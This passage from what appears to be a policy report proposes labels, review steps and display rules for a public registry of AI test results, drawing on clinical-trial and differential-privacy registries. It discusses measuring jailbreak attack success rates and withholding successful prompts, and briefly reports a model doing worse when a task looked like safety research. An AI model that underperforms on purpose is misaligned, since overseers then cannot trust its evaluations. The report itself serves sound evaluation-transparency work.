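| Benchmark score | Test version, part used and answer format | No | Yes | 59% in one virology format with 44% in the other |
| Benchmark score | Harness and reasoning effort | No | Yes | GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Fable 5.2's 79% |
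| Benchmark score | Attempts per task | Only from counts for each number of tries | Yes | One try with the best of four |
| Benchmark score | Temperature | No | Only if the test allows several tries | Two best-of-50 rates at different temperatures |
| Hallucination rate | Denominator | Yes, from the counts | No, if the counts are compulsory | Errors among all questions with errors among missed questions |
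| Time horizon | Success threshold | Roughly, from a fitted curve | Yes | A 50% horizon with an 80% horizon |
| Attack success rate | Attacker and attempt budget | No | Yes | A novice's day with a specialist's month |
| Attack success rate | Judge's error rates | Yes, for single attempts | If somebody has measured them | 46% with 60% for two equally safe systems |
| Risk level | Framework, version and status | No | Yes | OpenAI's "Critical" with Google's |
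| Outside evaluation | What the evaluators could reach, and for how long | No | Yes | Two days with an account with two months with the weights |
| Release date | None | Not needed | No | None |

The time zone can change a release date by only a day, and readers usually compare releases that are weeks or months apart. The developer's name doesn't depend on any test condition.

The epsilon row shows why a label is still needed when there is a formula. Readers can multiply epsilon by the number of words a person typed only if they know that the unit is a word. For the hallucination rate, however, raw counts can replace the label. Counts also help with attempts, since an entry that lists how many tasks were solved on the first try, within two tries and so on lets readers pick the number they care about.

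### Two entries with and without labels

Suppose a bank wants a programming assistant that is good at its job and hard to misuse. Larch sells one called Larch Code, and a rival called Heath sells Heath Code. Without labels, the registry shows this:

| | Larch Code | Heath Code |
|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 58% | 71% |
| Attack success rate | 24% | 6% |
| Outside testing | Yes | Yes |

Heath Code looks more capable and four times as hard to misuse. Here are the full entries.

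| Field | Larch Code | Heath Code |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and release date | Larch, 4 May | Heath, 20 May |
| Model version | Larch 3, 10 March | Heath 2, 2 May |
| Safeguards and tools | Filters on requests and answers; runs code; no web access | The same |
| Users' access | Paid accounts; 200 requests a day | The same |
| System used in both tests | As deployed | As deployed |
| Programming score | 58% | 71% |
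| Test | CodeTasks 2.1, private set, 200 tasks | The same |
| Harness and limits | The app itself; high effort; three hours per try | The same |
| Attempts per task | One | Four; a task counts as solved if any try passes |
| Counts | 116 solved | 88 solved on the first try, 142 within four |
| Grader | Automatic tests | The same |
| Attack success rate | 24% | 6% |
| Threat and goals | A user wants malicious software; 50 requests | The same 50 requests |
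| Attacker | Three security specialists; five days | Five people with no special training; one day |
| Attempts per request | Up to 100 | Up to 5 |
| Counts | 1 of 50 within 5 tries, 12 within 100 | 3 of 50 within 5 tries |
| Judge | An outside expert, who counted only working code | The same expert and rule |
| Outside testers' access | The app only; Larch could remove attack instructions from the report | The app only; Heath could block the whole report |
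| Other threats | Fraud: not tested | Fraud: not tested |

On the first try, Larch Code solved 58% of the tasks and Heath Code 44%. A gap that large on 200 tasks is unlikely to be chance, so Larch Code is the better choice for a programmer who wants the first answer to be right. If the bank has automatic tests that reject bad programs, Heath Code's 71% within four tries may be more relevant. But nobody has given Larch Code four tries. Its score within four could be anything from 58% upwards, so the bank can't tell which assistant would do better.

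The safeguard results no longer favour Heath Code either. Within five tries, attackers got malicious software from Larch Code for one request and from Heath Code for three. That difference could easily be chance, but Larch Code's attackers were specialists. Knowing they had 100 tries, they may have used the first few to explore, and they might have succeeded more often within five if they had only had five. Still, the bank has no good reason to think Heath Code is safer. It should also give the 6% less weight because Heath could have blocked the report if the rate had been higher.

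### Medical trials and security certificates

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of medical studies, deals with a similar problem. A drug might relieve pain after six weeks but not after six months, so "reduced pain" means little without a time. The register's *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies* marks each field as required, conditionally required or optional. Every outcome that investigators list must have a time frame. This is normally the period over which they assess each participant, not the length of the whole study.

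This applies even to outcomes that investigators don't have to list. They can leave out "other pre-specified outcome measures", but if they enter one, they must give its time frame. An AI registry could likewise let contributors omit an attack success rate, but require those who report one to state the attacker and attempt budget.

The register also has labels that are compulsory only in certain cases. According to training slides from the National Library of Medicine, investigators must describe the unit of analysis if it isn't the participant, for example if they counted eyes, lesions or implants. A treatment that worked in 60 of 100 eyes may have helped between 30 and 60 patients. Most readers would assume a trial counted people, so people are a sensible default unit.

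Staff check the time frames by hand. *Major Issue* (2022), a guide from the University of Colorado's medical campus, CU Anschutz, lists "Duration of study" and "End of Study" as entries the register would reject, and "Baseline, 6 Weeks" as an acceptable one. Another CU Anschutz guide lists this field among the most common reasons for rejection. Making a field compulsory isn't enough, because people fill it with vague phrases. In an AI registry, "standard harness" or "several attempts" would be just as vague.

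The register has had more trouble with details that don't have their own compulsory field. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual check of the outcomes of 75 trials. Only 12.8% of outcomes were complete when investigators first registered them, compared with 74.5% in the latest versions. This measure left out time frames, so the gaps were all in details that investigators enter as free text. For example, only 21.9% of the original outcomes made clear whether the analysis would treat the results as categories or as continuous numbers. "Change in pain" could mean the average fall in a pain score or the share of patients whose pain fell by half, and a drug might do well on only one of these measures.

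Time frames were compulsory, but in a larger sample of 150 trials, Ying and colleagues found that investigators had redefined the time point for 34.3% of the outcomes that appeared in both the first and latest versions. Some changes were probably improvements, but investigators who have seen their data can choose the time at which the treatment looks best. An AI developer could do the same with the attempt budget. Contributors should therefore state whether they chose a test's conditions before or after seeing any results.

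Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. Each certificate applies only to a named version of a product in its evaluated configuration, meaning the components and settings that the testers examined. If a buyer turns on a feature that the testers left out, the certificate doesn't cover the resulting configuration. This approach is precise, but it burdens buyers, who have to compare their own settings with the certified ones. The closest equivalent in an AI registry is the label for whether the tested system is the deployed one.

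### What STREAM and audit cards already cover

Designers can adapt some AI labels from existing reporting criteria. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model has knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons. Most have a minimum and a fuller version. For example, a report must at least describe how testers prompted the model and what tools it had. For full credit, it must also give settings such as the temperature and the limits on time or tokens.

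*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader checklist for any evaluation of an AI system, with more attention to the evaluators and their working conditions. The table compares the two checklists.

| Label | STREAM | Audit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Yes, and whether it matches the deployed one | Yes |
| State of the safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Harness and tools | Yes | Yes |
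| Threat model | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts and limits per task | Yes | No separate question |
| Answer format and grader | Yes | No separate question |
| Evaluators' access | No | Yes |
| Evaluators' time | Partly: time spent on getting past safeguards, and time allowed for interpreting results before release | Yes |
| Contracts and confidentiality agreements | No | Yes |
| Users' access | No | Only the intended users and uses |

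Both cover the version, safeguards, harness and threat model, which gives some support for making these labels compulsory. STREAM is for benchmarks and doesn't cover tests in which people attack a system, so a registry would need another source for its labels for attackers. McCaslin and colleagues expect, though, that STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity.

Audit cards also include a statement of what would make the result obsolete, such as further training or a new use, which the labels proposed so far don't cover. By the four questions this isn't a scope label, because it doesn't affect the value, but it could be a useful optional field. None of the 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 that Staufer, Yang and colleagues examined included such a statement, and only seven specified the evaluators' access or resources.

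Developers' reports also leave out much of what STREAM covers. Reed and colleagues graded reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Within the o3 report, one test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and another 8 of 22. On versions of the virology test, Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report by copying another's. But none of the reports gave full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, which readers need to judge the harness.

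### Would full labelling defeat its own purpose?

With enough labels, every entry could be unique, leaving no two that can be compared. Suppose a registry has 500 entries, and each label has three equally common values that don't depend on the other labels. If two entries had to match on five labels, about 500 of the 124,750 possible pairs would qualify. If they had to match on ten, only about two would. Real labels would match more often, because many testers use the same software and settings, but each extra requirement would still remove comparisons.

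But removing labels wouldn't make those entries more alike. Larch Code and Heath Code were no more comparable when the registry showed only percentages. The better response is to require a match only on labels that matter for the question and that no formula can convert. A buyer comparing programming scores, for example, can ignore how long each company keeps customer data.

The second half of the objection is that long forms put people off. Reuel and colleagues argue that asking evaluators to fill in new checklists repeats work they have already done for other documents, and that few people have adopted such forms. Across the 635 benchmarks on their website, which collects most of its information automatically, the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Staufer, Yang and colleagues accept that audit cards would take time that evaluators often don't have, especially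 in small organisations.

ClinicalTrials.gov has compulsory fields and more than 477,000 studies, but laws and funding rules require many investigators to register. Its size therefore may not show that contributors would accept compulsory fields in an AI registry, which might have to rely on volunteers.

A small compulsory core would help with both problems. Medical researchers have a similar core in the five elements of a fully specified outcome. *Outcomes in Cochrane Systematic Reviews Addressing Four Common Eye Conditions* illustrates them with eyesight: the subject (sharpness of vision), the instrument (a particular eye chart), the measure for each patient (change since the start), the way of combining patients' results (an average) and the time (three months). *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* adds that the instrument's name should include its version, any changes to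 it and the part used, much like the label for a benchmark.

An AI test result could have four compulsory labels: the system tested and its safeguards, the test's version and format, the harness and effort, and the number of attempts with the counts. Some values would need a fifth, such as the attacker for an attack success rate, the threshold for a time horizon, or the evaluators' access for an outside test. A risk level would need only its framework, version and status. Whoever ran the test should already have this information. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a three-page template.

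Some contributors will copy old results without knowing the conditions. They should be able to enter "unknown", which would keep the result in the registry but out of any ranking that depends on the missing label. The organisation that ran the test shouldn't have that option. If it can't publish a detail for security reasons, the registry could borrow a rule from STREAM. Under that rule, a developer shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which publicly vouches for it.

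A small core of compulsory labels might leave out something important. Few designers would have made the stated purpose of a task compulsory before OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse when the task appeared to be safety research. The designers will have to add labels as such evidence appears, and mark them "unknown" in older entries.

Another option is to have everyone run the same test under the same conditions, as ARC Prize does with its standard harness. Readers can then rank the scores directly, but the conditions may not resemble any product, and poorly chosen ones can hide real differences, as the single-answer format did for o3 and o1. Running the test can also cost more than a small developer can afford, as GPT-6 Astra's runs with that harness did. Standard conditions are therefore worth requiring only for a few cheap, widely used tests, alongside results from the product's own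 setup.

The DP registry uses tiers to let contributors with little information take part and to reward those who disclose more. But each tier applies to a whole entry, so the tiers in the draft by Altman and colleagues don't by themselves keep an epsilon and its unit together. An AI registry could keep tiers for optional details such as the judge's error rates or the evaluators' contracts. The core labels should be compulsory for every score, whatever the entry's tier.

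## Collecting, checking and displaying entries

Compulsory labels help only if contributors fill them in correctly and readers notice them. Altman and colleagues propose a procedure for collecting and checking entries in the DP registry, and Nanayakkara and colleagues watched practitioners use a prototype. An AI registry could reuse much of this work, but it would also have to handle independent tests, frequent changes and details that could help an attacker.

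### Sources for each field

Altman and colleagues want every field to have a trust basis, which is the kind of source that supports it. They list four kinds, shown here with AI examples.

| Trust basis | Source | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| TB-1 | Peer-reviewed publication | A journal article that tests a chat app's filters |
| TB-2 | Formal publication by the organisation that runs the system | A developer's system card |
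| TB-3 | Attestation by an identified representative, sent from an official domain | A statement from Larch about which filters were on |
| TB-4 | Other public source, such as a blog post or conference talk | A government institute's test report |

The last example shows a problem with using this list for AI. AISI's report on Zero Energy came from neither a journal nor OpenAI, so it would count as TB-4. Editors give TB-4 claims an extra plausibility review, and the registry visibly marks the fields that rely on them. OpenAI's account of the same model would be TB-2 and have no such mark. Ranking the publisher above outsiders makes sense for differential privacy, because the publisher knows its algorithm and outsiders usually don't. But the best source for a safeguard test is whoever ran it. An AI registry therefore needs a fifth trust basis, for formal reports by outside testers.

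Recording the basis for each field is better than listing sources at the end of an entry. For example, Microsoft's description of its reply suggestions supports the ε of 4, but Desfontaines inferred from another post that this ε covers six months of a user's data. A single list of sources would make the two claims look equally well supported. One participant in the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues asked for this kind of referencing, with a pointer for nearly every claim, as on Wikipedia.

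Altman and colleagues exclude hearsay, purely promotional material and third-party reports without a primary source. An organisation that has never announced its system can still register it through an attestation.

### From draft to approved entry

If Larch registered its chat app under the DP registry's current rules, it would submit the entry through GitHub, a website for sharing code and data, according to OpenDP's *Contributing*. Under the proposal by Altman and colleagues, the entry could have any of six statuses.

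| Status | Meaning | On the public site? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The record is in the registry's files, but Larch is still working on it | No |
| Pending | Larch considers it complete and wants the editorial board to review it | No |
| Changes Required | The board has sent it back, or has taken down a published entry | No |
| Approved | The board has accepted it | Yes |
| Approved (Update Requested) | The board thinks the system has changed or doubts part of the entry | Yes |
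| Approved (Pending) | Larch has revised the published entry and the board hasn't yet reviewed the revision | Apparently yes |

When Larch revises an entry, the site links to a comparison of the old and new text. New contributors receive training in how to fill in the registry's fields from a white paper or blog post, and an organisation without trained staff can work with somebody from the project. If an entry relies on a published case study, the case study has to link back to the entry, which gives some assurance that the organisation knows the entry exists.

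The editors check that an entry is complete, that its fields don't contradict each other and that its sources are clear. They don't inspect code, and they judge correctness only to reject implausible claims. According to the slides for *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, the board doesn't evaluate a deployment's quality.

A field or a whole entry can also get the label "Verified" if two reviewers confirm the claim against its source or in a structured interview with the organisation. This check would catch some of the errors described earlier. For instance, VentureBeat's table listed a 4.7% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 under coding, but reviewers who checked Anthropic's system card would have seen that the figure came from a test of tool use.

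But a wrong number could pass the same check. The paper on household electricity data reported ε = 0.843, so two reviewers could have marked that value as verified, although the correct formula gives at least 4.72. The label "matches source" would be more accurate than "verified".

An AI registry could add two checks. Its software could check the arithmetic, for example whether Larch's 124 solved, 61 failed, 5 declined and 10 unfinished tasks add up to 200 and give the stated 62%. Editors could also check a random sample of entries against the test records. If five entries in 100 were wrong and the editors checked ten, they would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one error. Sampling would miss many errors, but contributors who knew that their records might be checked would probably take more care.

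The board's voting rules need correcting before anyone copies them. Altman and colleagues allow a board of three to nine members but require at least six to be present for any decision, so a board of five could never approve an entry. If the members can't reach consensus, a motion needs a two-thirds majority with support from at least four of the five stakeholder groups listed in the draft: academics, practitioner bodies, industry, data protection lawyers and regulators. This rule protects the registry from capture by large companies, which one study participant feared, but it would be slow for a system whose filters change every few weeks. An AI board should probably vote on disputes and leave routine entries to two trained reviewers.

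### How practitioners used the registry

Nanayakkara and colleagues recruited 16 people who had made or evaluated a real DP deployment. Each spent about an hour with the prototype, which held 21 deployments: ten at Tier 3, eight at Tier 2 and three at Tier 1. They thought aloud while working through four tasks, then answered questions about the registry's prospects.

In the first task, participants read about a deployment they already knew. Most learned something, even when their general view of differential privacy stayed the same. One learned that the US Census Bureau had attacked its own earlier release to see how many people it could identify. Another noticed that Wikimedia doesn't keep lasting identifiers for its readers, and wondered whether a reader whose identifier changes might lose more privacy than the epsilon implies.

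The second task was to pick a good deployment and a poor one. Participants gave epsilon a lot of attention but generally read it together with its privacy unit. One explained that a guarantee for each user-day gives little protection against an attacker who can watch the same user for a long time. Participants also considered whether the statistics would benefit society, whether the data needed such strong protection and who could see the raw data. A few wanted to know how accurate the published results were, which the schema doesn't cover.

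Many participants also treated the transparency tier as a sign of quality, although the researchers had told them that it wasn't. One assumed that an organisation had made a worse choice wherever an entry gave no information. Another guessed that deployments with empty cells in the table were of lower quality.

For the third task, participants planned a new deployment. They mostly decided from their own knowledge whether differential privacy was suitable, then looked for similar systems to copy from. Some searched for the same kind of product, such as summary statistics, and others for the same kind of data, such as health surveys. Two also wanted to filter by dataset size, which the prototype didn't allow. One said they would try to choose parameters that put them in the top 5% or 10%.

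In the last task, participants looked for emerging norms. They noticed that most deployments came from technology companies and that pure differential privacy was the most common variant. Several warned against drawing conclusions from 21 deployments that the researchers had selected from public reports. Two worried that people would copy popular choices even when they were poor, and one of them said the reason for a decision would become "because everyone else was doing it".

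A sample of sixteen people recruited through professional contacts can't show how common these reactions are. The participants were also experts, with an average familiarity of 4.5 on a five-point scale, so a journalist or a software buyer might well read epsilon without its unit. The prototype put the unit and the parameters in the same column, so the study doesn't show whether even experts would have looked for the unit elsewhere. The finding about tiers is more worrying, because these readers knew the subject and had heard the correct definition less than an hour earlier.

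### Displaying a value with its labels

The safest response to these findings is to put the core labels in the same cell as the value. Here are two results for Claude Opus 4.5 in both styles.

| Value alone | Value with its labels |
|---|---|
| 63.0% | 63.0% within 100 attempts; tool use; ready-made attacks from Gray Swan |
| 10.0% | 10.0% within 200 attempts; coding with extended thinking; adaptive attacker (Shade) |

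In the left column, the model seems to have become much safer or to have two contradictory scores. Anyone who copies a cell from the right column also copies the conditions. Downloads should keep the conditions with the scores too. Altman and colleagues plan to release the whole database under an open licence, and users can easily delete labels stored in separate spreadsheet columns. An AI registry could add a column of text like that in the right column, next to the plain numbers.

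Readers should also have to filter entries before they can sort them. The site could disable the sort button for benchmark scores until a reader has chosen a test version, a harness and a number of attempts. It could then show how many entries match. One study participant asked for something similar, a chart of epsilon values for a given privacy unit.

Without such a filter, a target like "the top 10%" can reward a company for changing how it reports its protection instead of improving it. Suppose a taxi company protects each passenger with ε = 5, and nobody takes more than ten trips. If it changed the unit to a single trip, it could report ε = 0.5 without adding noise. It would move far up a list sorted by epsilon, though its passengers' protection would be the same. An AI developer could do the same by reporting its attack success rate after one attempt instead of 100.

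The registry shouldn't publish an overall ranking. Whoever compiled it would have to decide how many points of programming ability make up for a point of attack success, and a bank and a school would choose differently. Rankings may also discourage organisations from registering weaker systems. One participant told Nanayakkara and colleagues that organisations might not register a system if it would make them look bad. Newspapers could still make their own league tables from the open data, but they would at least have the labels.

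Tiers need a different name or a less prominent place. "Tier 3" sounds like a grade, whereas "detailed documentation" describes what the reader will find. Readers have some reason to be suspicious of a sparse entry, because a company with a flattering detail would want to include it, and that suspicion gives companies a motive to disclose more. But a prominent tier badge would encourage readers to judge a company's safeguards by how much it has documented about them.

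The site could show the contributor's reason beside each choice, so that popular choices don't become standards by default. If 30 entries allow ten attempts per attack goal, a newcomer may copy that number without knowing that most of those developers suspend accounts after ten dangerous requests. A newcomer whose product has no suspensions should test many more attempts per goal.

Trend charts should also state how many entries they include and how those entries came to be included. Some participants wanted official advice as well, such as a range of epsilons that NIST considers very strong, but Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that experts mostly don't agree on such ranges yet.

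Both the study and the NIST draft suggest a discussion board, where people could question a common choice in public. One participant thought that comment threads would make the registry look less authoritative and preferred a private address for corrections. An AI registry needs a public board for comments such as a question about an unclear denominator, and a private address for comments that can't be public, such as an explanation of how to get past a filter.

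### Would AI developers contribute?

Dwork and colleagues doubted that firms would disclose their epsilons voluntarily and gave several possible reasons. Firms may believe that secrecy makes their defences harder to attack, or that buyers can't use technical details. Precise statements also take work to keep accurate, and they create legal risk if the firm's practice differs. Dwork and colleagues therefore wanted a disclosure law in the tradition of "right to know" laws, which open firms' practices to public scrutiny, rather than one that mainly informs buyers, as food labels do.

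The practitioners interviewed six years later had similar worries. One told Nanayakkara and colleagues that regulators could eventually use any disclosure against the organisation that made it. Another said that a company might not want to draw attention to the sensitive data it was using, even if it protected that data well. Several mentioned the time an entry would take. But two said they would register their own deployments, and others expected precedents in the registry to help them persuade their organisations' legal teams.

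The NIST draft partly addresses the legal worry. Altman and colleagues describe a voluntary registry and treat a self-reported entry as a promise about an organisation's practices at a particular time, so an old entry needn't be a false statement about current practices. But they also recommend the registry to policy makers as a practical tool for assessing compliance and demanding stronger protections. A company lawyer could reasonably advise against contributing, because even if the registry's operators promise not to judge quality, they can't promise that regulators won't.

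In comments on a separate NIST draft about documenting AI models and datasets, the software trade association BSA (2025) asked for tiers of transparency, better protection for proprietary information and compatibility with existing transparency efforts. The DP registry already has tiers and accepts only non-proprietary information. In an AI registry, though, a developer could call its harness or attempt budget proprietary and publish the score without it. The registry should exclude such a score from comparisons, as it would a score missing any other label.

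AI developers' behaviour so far suggests that the 2019 prediction was about half right. Developers volunteer the values that a registry would record but leave out many of the labels. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. It found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often say little about their methods and give too little detail for anyone to reproduce the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

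The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

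The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 needs its own scope label. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition changed the indicators, made several stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But some of the decline was real, because some companies stopped disclosing things they had previously published. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

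A registry could still start without the developers' help. The index's researchers themselves wrote the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. They used an AI agent to search for some of it, and a person reviewed everything the agent found. Nanayakkara and colleagues propose a similar process for DP entries, in which an agent would attach a quotation to each field and mark the value as stated, inferred or unspecified, and an expert would correct the result. They also suggest that DP software could export its settings straight into an entry, which would be less error-prone than copying them from a paper.

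Asking companies directly can produce more. In the 2024 edition, companies made new information public for an average of 16.6 indicators each. Neither method will uncover a number that a developer prefers to hide, but a law would help with that.

Two recent sets of rules come close. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model that states the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The largest developers must also publish their safety framework, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.

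The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to publish summaries of their risk frameworks and model reports when this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They send fuller versions to the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about usage policies, for example. This may simply be because companies that were already more open were also more willing to sign.

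These rules would help fill in several fields, including the release date, the intended uses and whether outsiders tested the model. But they require summaries of results, and a company could write an honest summary without giving the attempt budget, the harness or the judge's error rates. A disclosure law would therefore be more useful to a registry if it required companies to include the core labels whenever they published a score. This would demand less than requiring every company to run and publish a particular test, and developers already know these details about their own tests.

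### Keeping entries up to date

The Census Bureau published its redistricting data once, so a registry entry for that data can stay accurate for years. AI systems change much faster. The December 2025 edition of the Transparency Index took a year to produce, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 as the OpenAI model it scored, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August. One participant in the DP study raised the same problem. Companies start and stop projects and change their parameters all the time, and it wasn't clear who would report these changes to the registry.

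A test result remains a true record of what happened on a certain day, even after it stops describing the current system. An AI registry should therefore never delete an old result, but should stop presenting it as current when one of these events occurs.

| Event | What the registry should do |
|---|---|
| New model version, filters, tools or standing instructions | Close the entry with an end date, open a new one and carry over the old results as tests of an earlier system |
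| Somebody publishes a new attack that works | Flag the attack success rate until there is a new test |
| The test's questions leak or its version changes | Flag the capability score |
| The system becomes public, or its weights do | Add a new access label with a date |
| The developer revises its risk framework | Keep the old level with its version, and ask for the new one |
| The developer withdraws the system | Add an end date and keep the entry visible |

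Contributors will miss some of these events or keep quiet about them, so anyone should be able to report one. The DP registry keeps entries with the status "Approved (Update Requested)" on its public site. This status would suit an AI registry too, as long as readers can see it next to the affected value. If it appeared only at the bottom of the page, readers could keep using a 6% attack success rate for months after someone found a way round the filters.

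Expiry dates would deal with changes that nobody reports. Ninety days seems reasonable for attack success rates and users' access, and a year for capability scores. A hash of a model file needs no expiry date, because any change to the file changes the hash. These periods are a matter of judgement, and a period short enough to be safe would be impractical for some systems. GPT-5's attack success rate, for example, fell from 89% to below 1% within two weeks. After a value expired, the registry would still show it but leave it out of comparisons of current systems until the developer confirmed that nothing relevant had changed.

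With 200 entries and a 90-day limit, the registry would receive about 800 confirmations a year (15 or 16 a week). An editorial board that meets periodically couldn't discuss them all. Software could accept a confirmation if the product still reported the same model version, and send the rest to a reviewer. Some developers would click "no change" without checking, so each confirmation should name the person who gave it and list the version, filters and tools they confirmed.

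Old versions of an entry are also worth keeping because a company may stop disclosing some of its figures. According to Wan and colleagues, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. A registry that overwrote its fields would have lost those figures. Altman and colleagues plan to keep the DP registry's entire change log, whereas the rules for the EU's database of high-risk AI systems don't require it to preserve old values.

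### What should stay private

An organisation can publish its epsilon without weakening its protection, which Dwork and colleagues use as an argument for disclosure. But publishing details of AI safeguards can weaken them, because a prompt that got past a filter once may work again. The table separates the information readers need from information that would mainly help an attacker.

| Publish | Keep private |
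|---|---|
| How many attacks succeeded, and within how many attempts | The prompts that worked |
| Which kinds of filter were on | The filters' exact rules and thresholds |
| Weaknesses that the developer has fixed | How to exploit a weakness that it hasn't fixed |
| The test's name, version and number of questions | The questions and answers of a private test |
| What counted as a successful attack | The dangerous answers themselves |

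All the core labels for a safeguard test can be public, including the attackers' skill and the number of tries.

The DP registry's submission process would be unsafe for the right-hand column. The discussion of a submission on GitHub is public even while the entry is a draft, and the permanent change log would keep any passage that was later deleted. An AI registry would need a private way to submit test records, and reviewers would have to check each entry for dangerous details before any part of it became public.

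Hidden details should leave a visible trace. Without one, readers can't tell whether Larch kept its test records private or never made any. For the invented safeguard test of its chat app, the entry could show this:

| Field | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Withheld | Full text of 964 attempts, including 3 that succeeded |
| Reason | Would help attackers |
| Held by | The registry |
| Seen by | Two approved researchers, who confirmed the counts |
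| Effect on the result | None |
| Next review | 1 October |

The reason should come from a short list, such as security, trade secrets or customers' privacy, because readers may accept one and doubt another. SB 53 similarly lets developers remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other things. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The review date matters because many details need to stay secret only for a time. For example, Larch may be able to publish the three successful attempts once it has fixed the weakness behind them.

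Larch could also publish a hash of the withheld file. If somebody questioned the test a year later, an approved researcher could recalculate the hash to confirm that Larch hadn't altered the records since, though this wouldn't show that they were accurate to begin with. Larch should also add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only something short, such as a filter's threshold, an outsider could hash every likely value and see which one matched.
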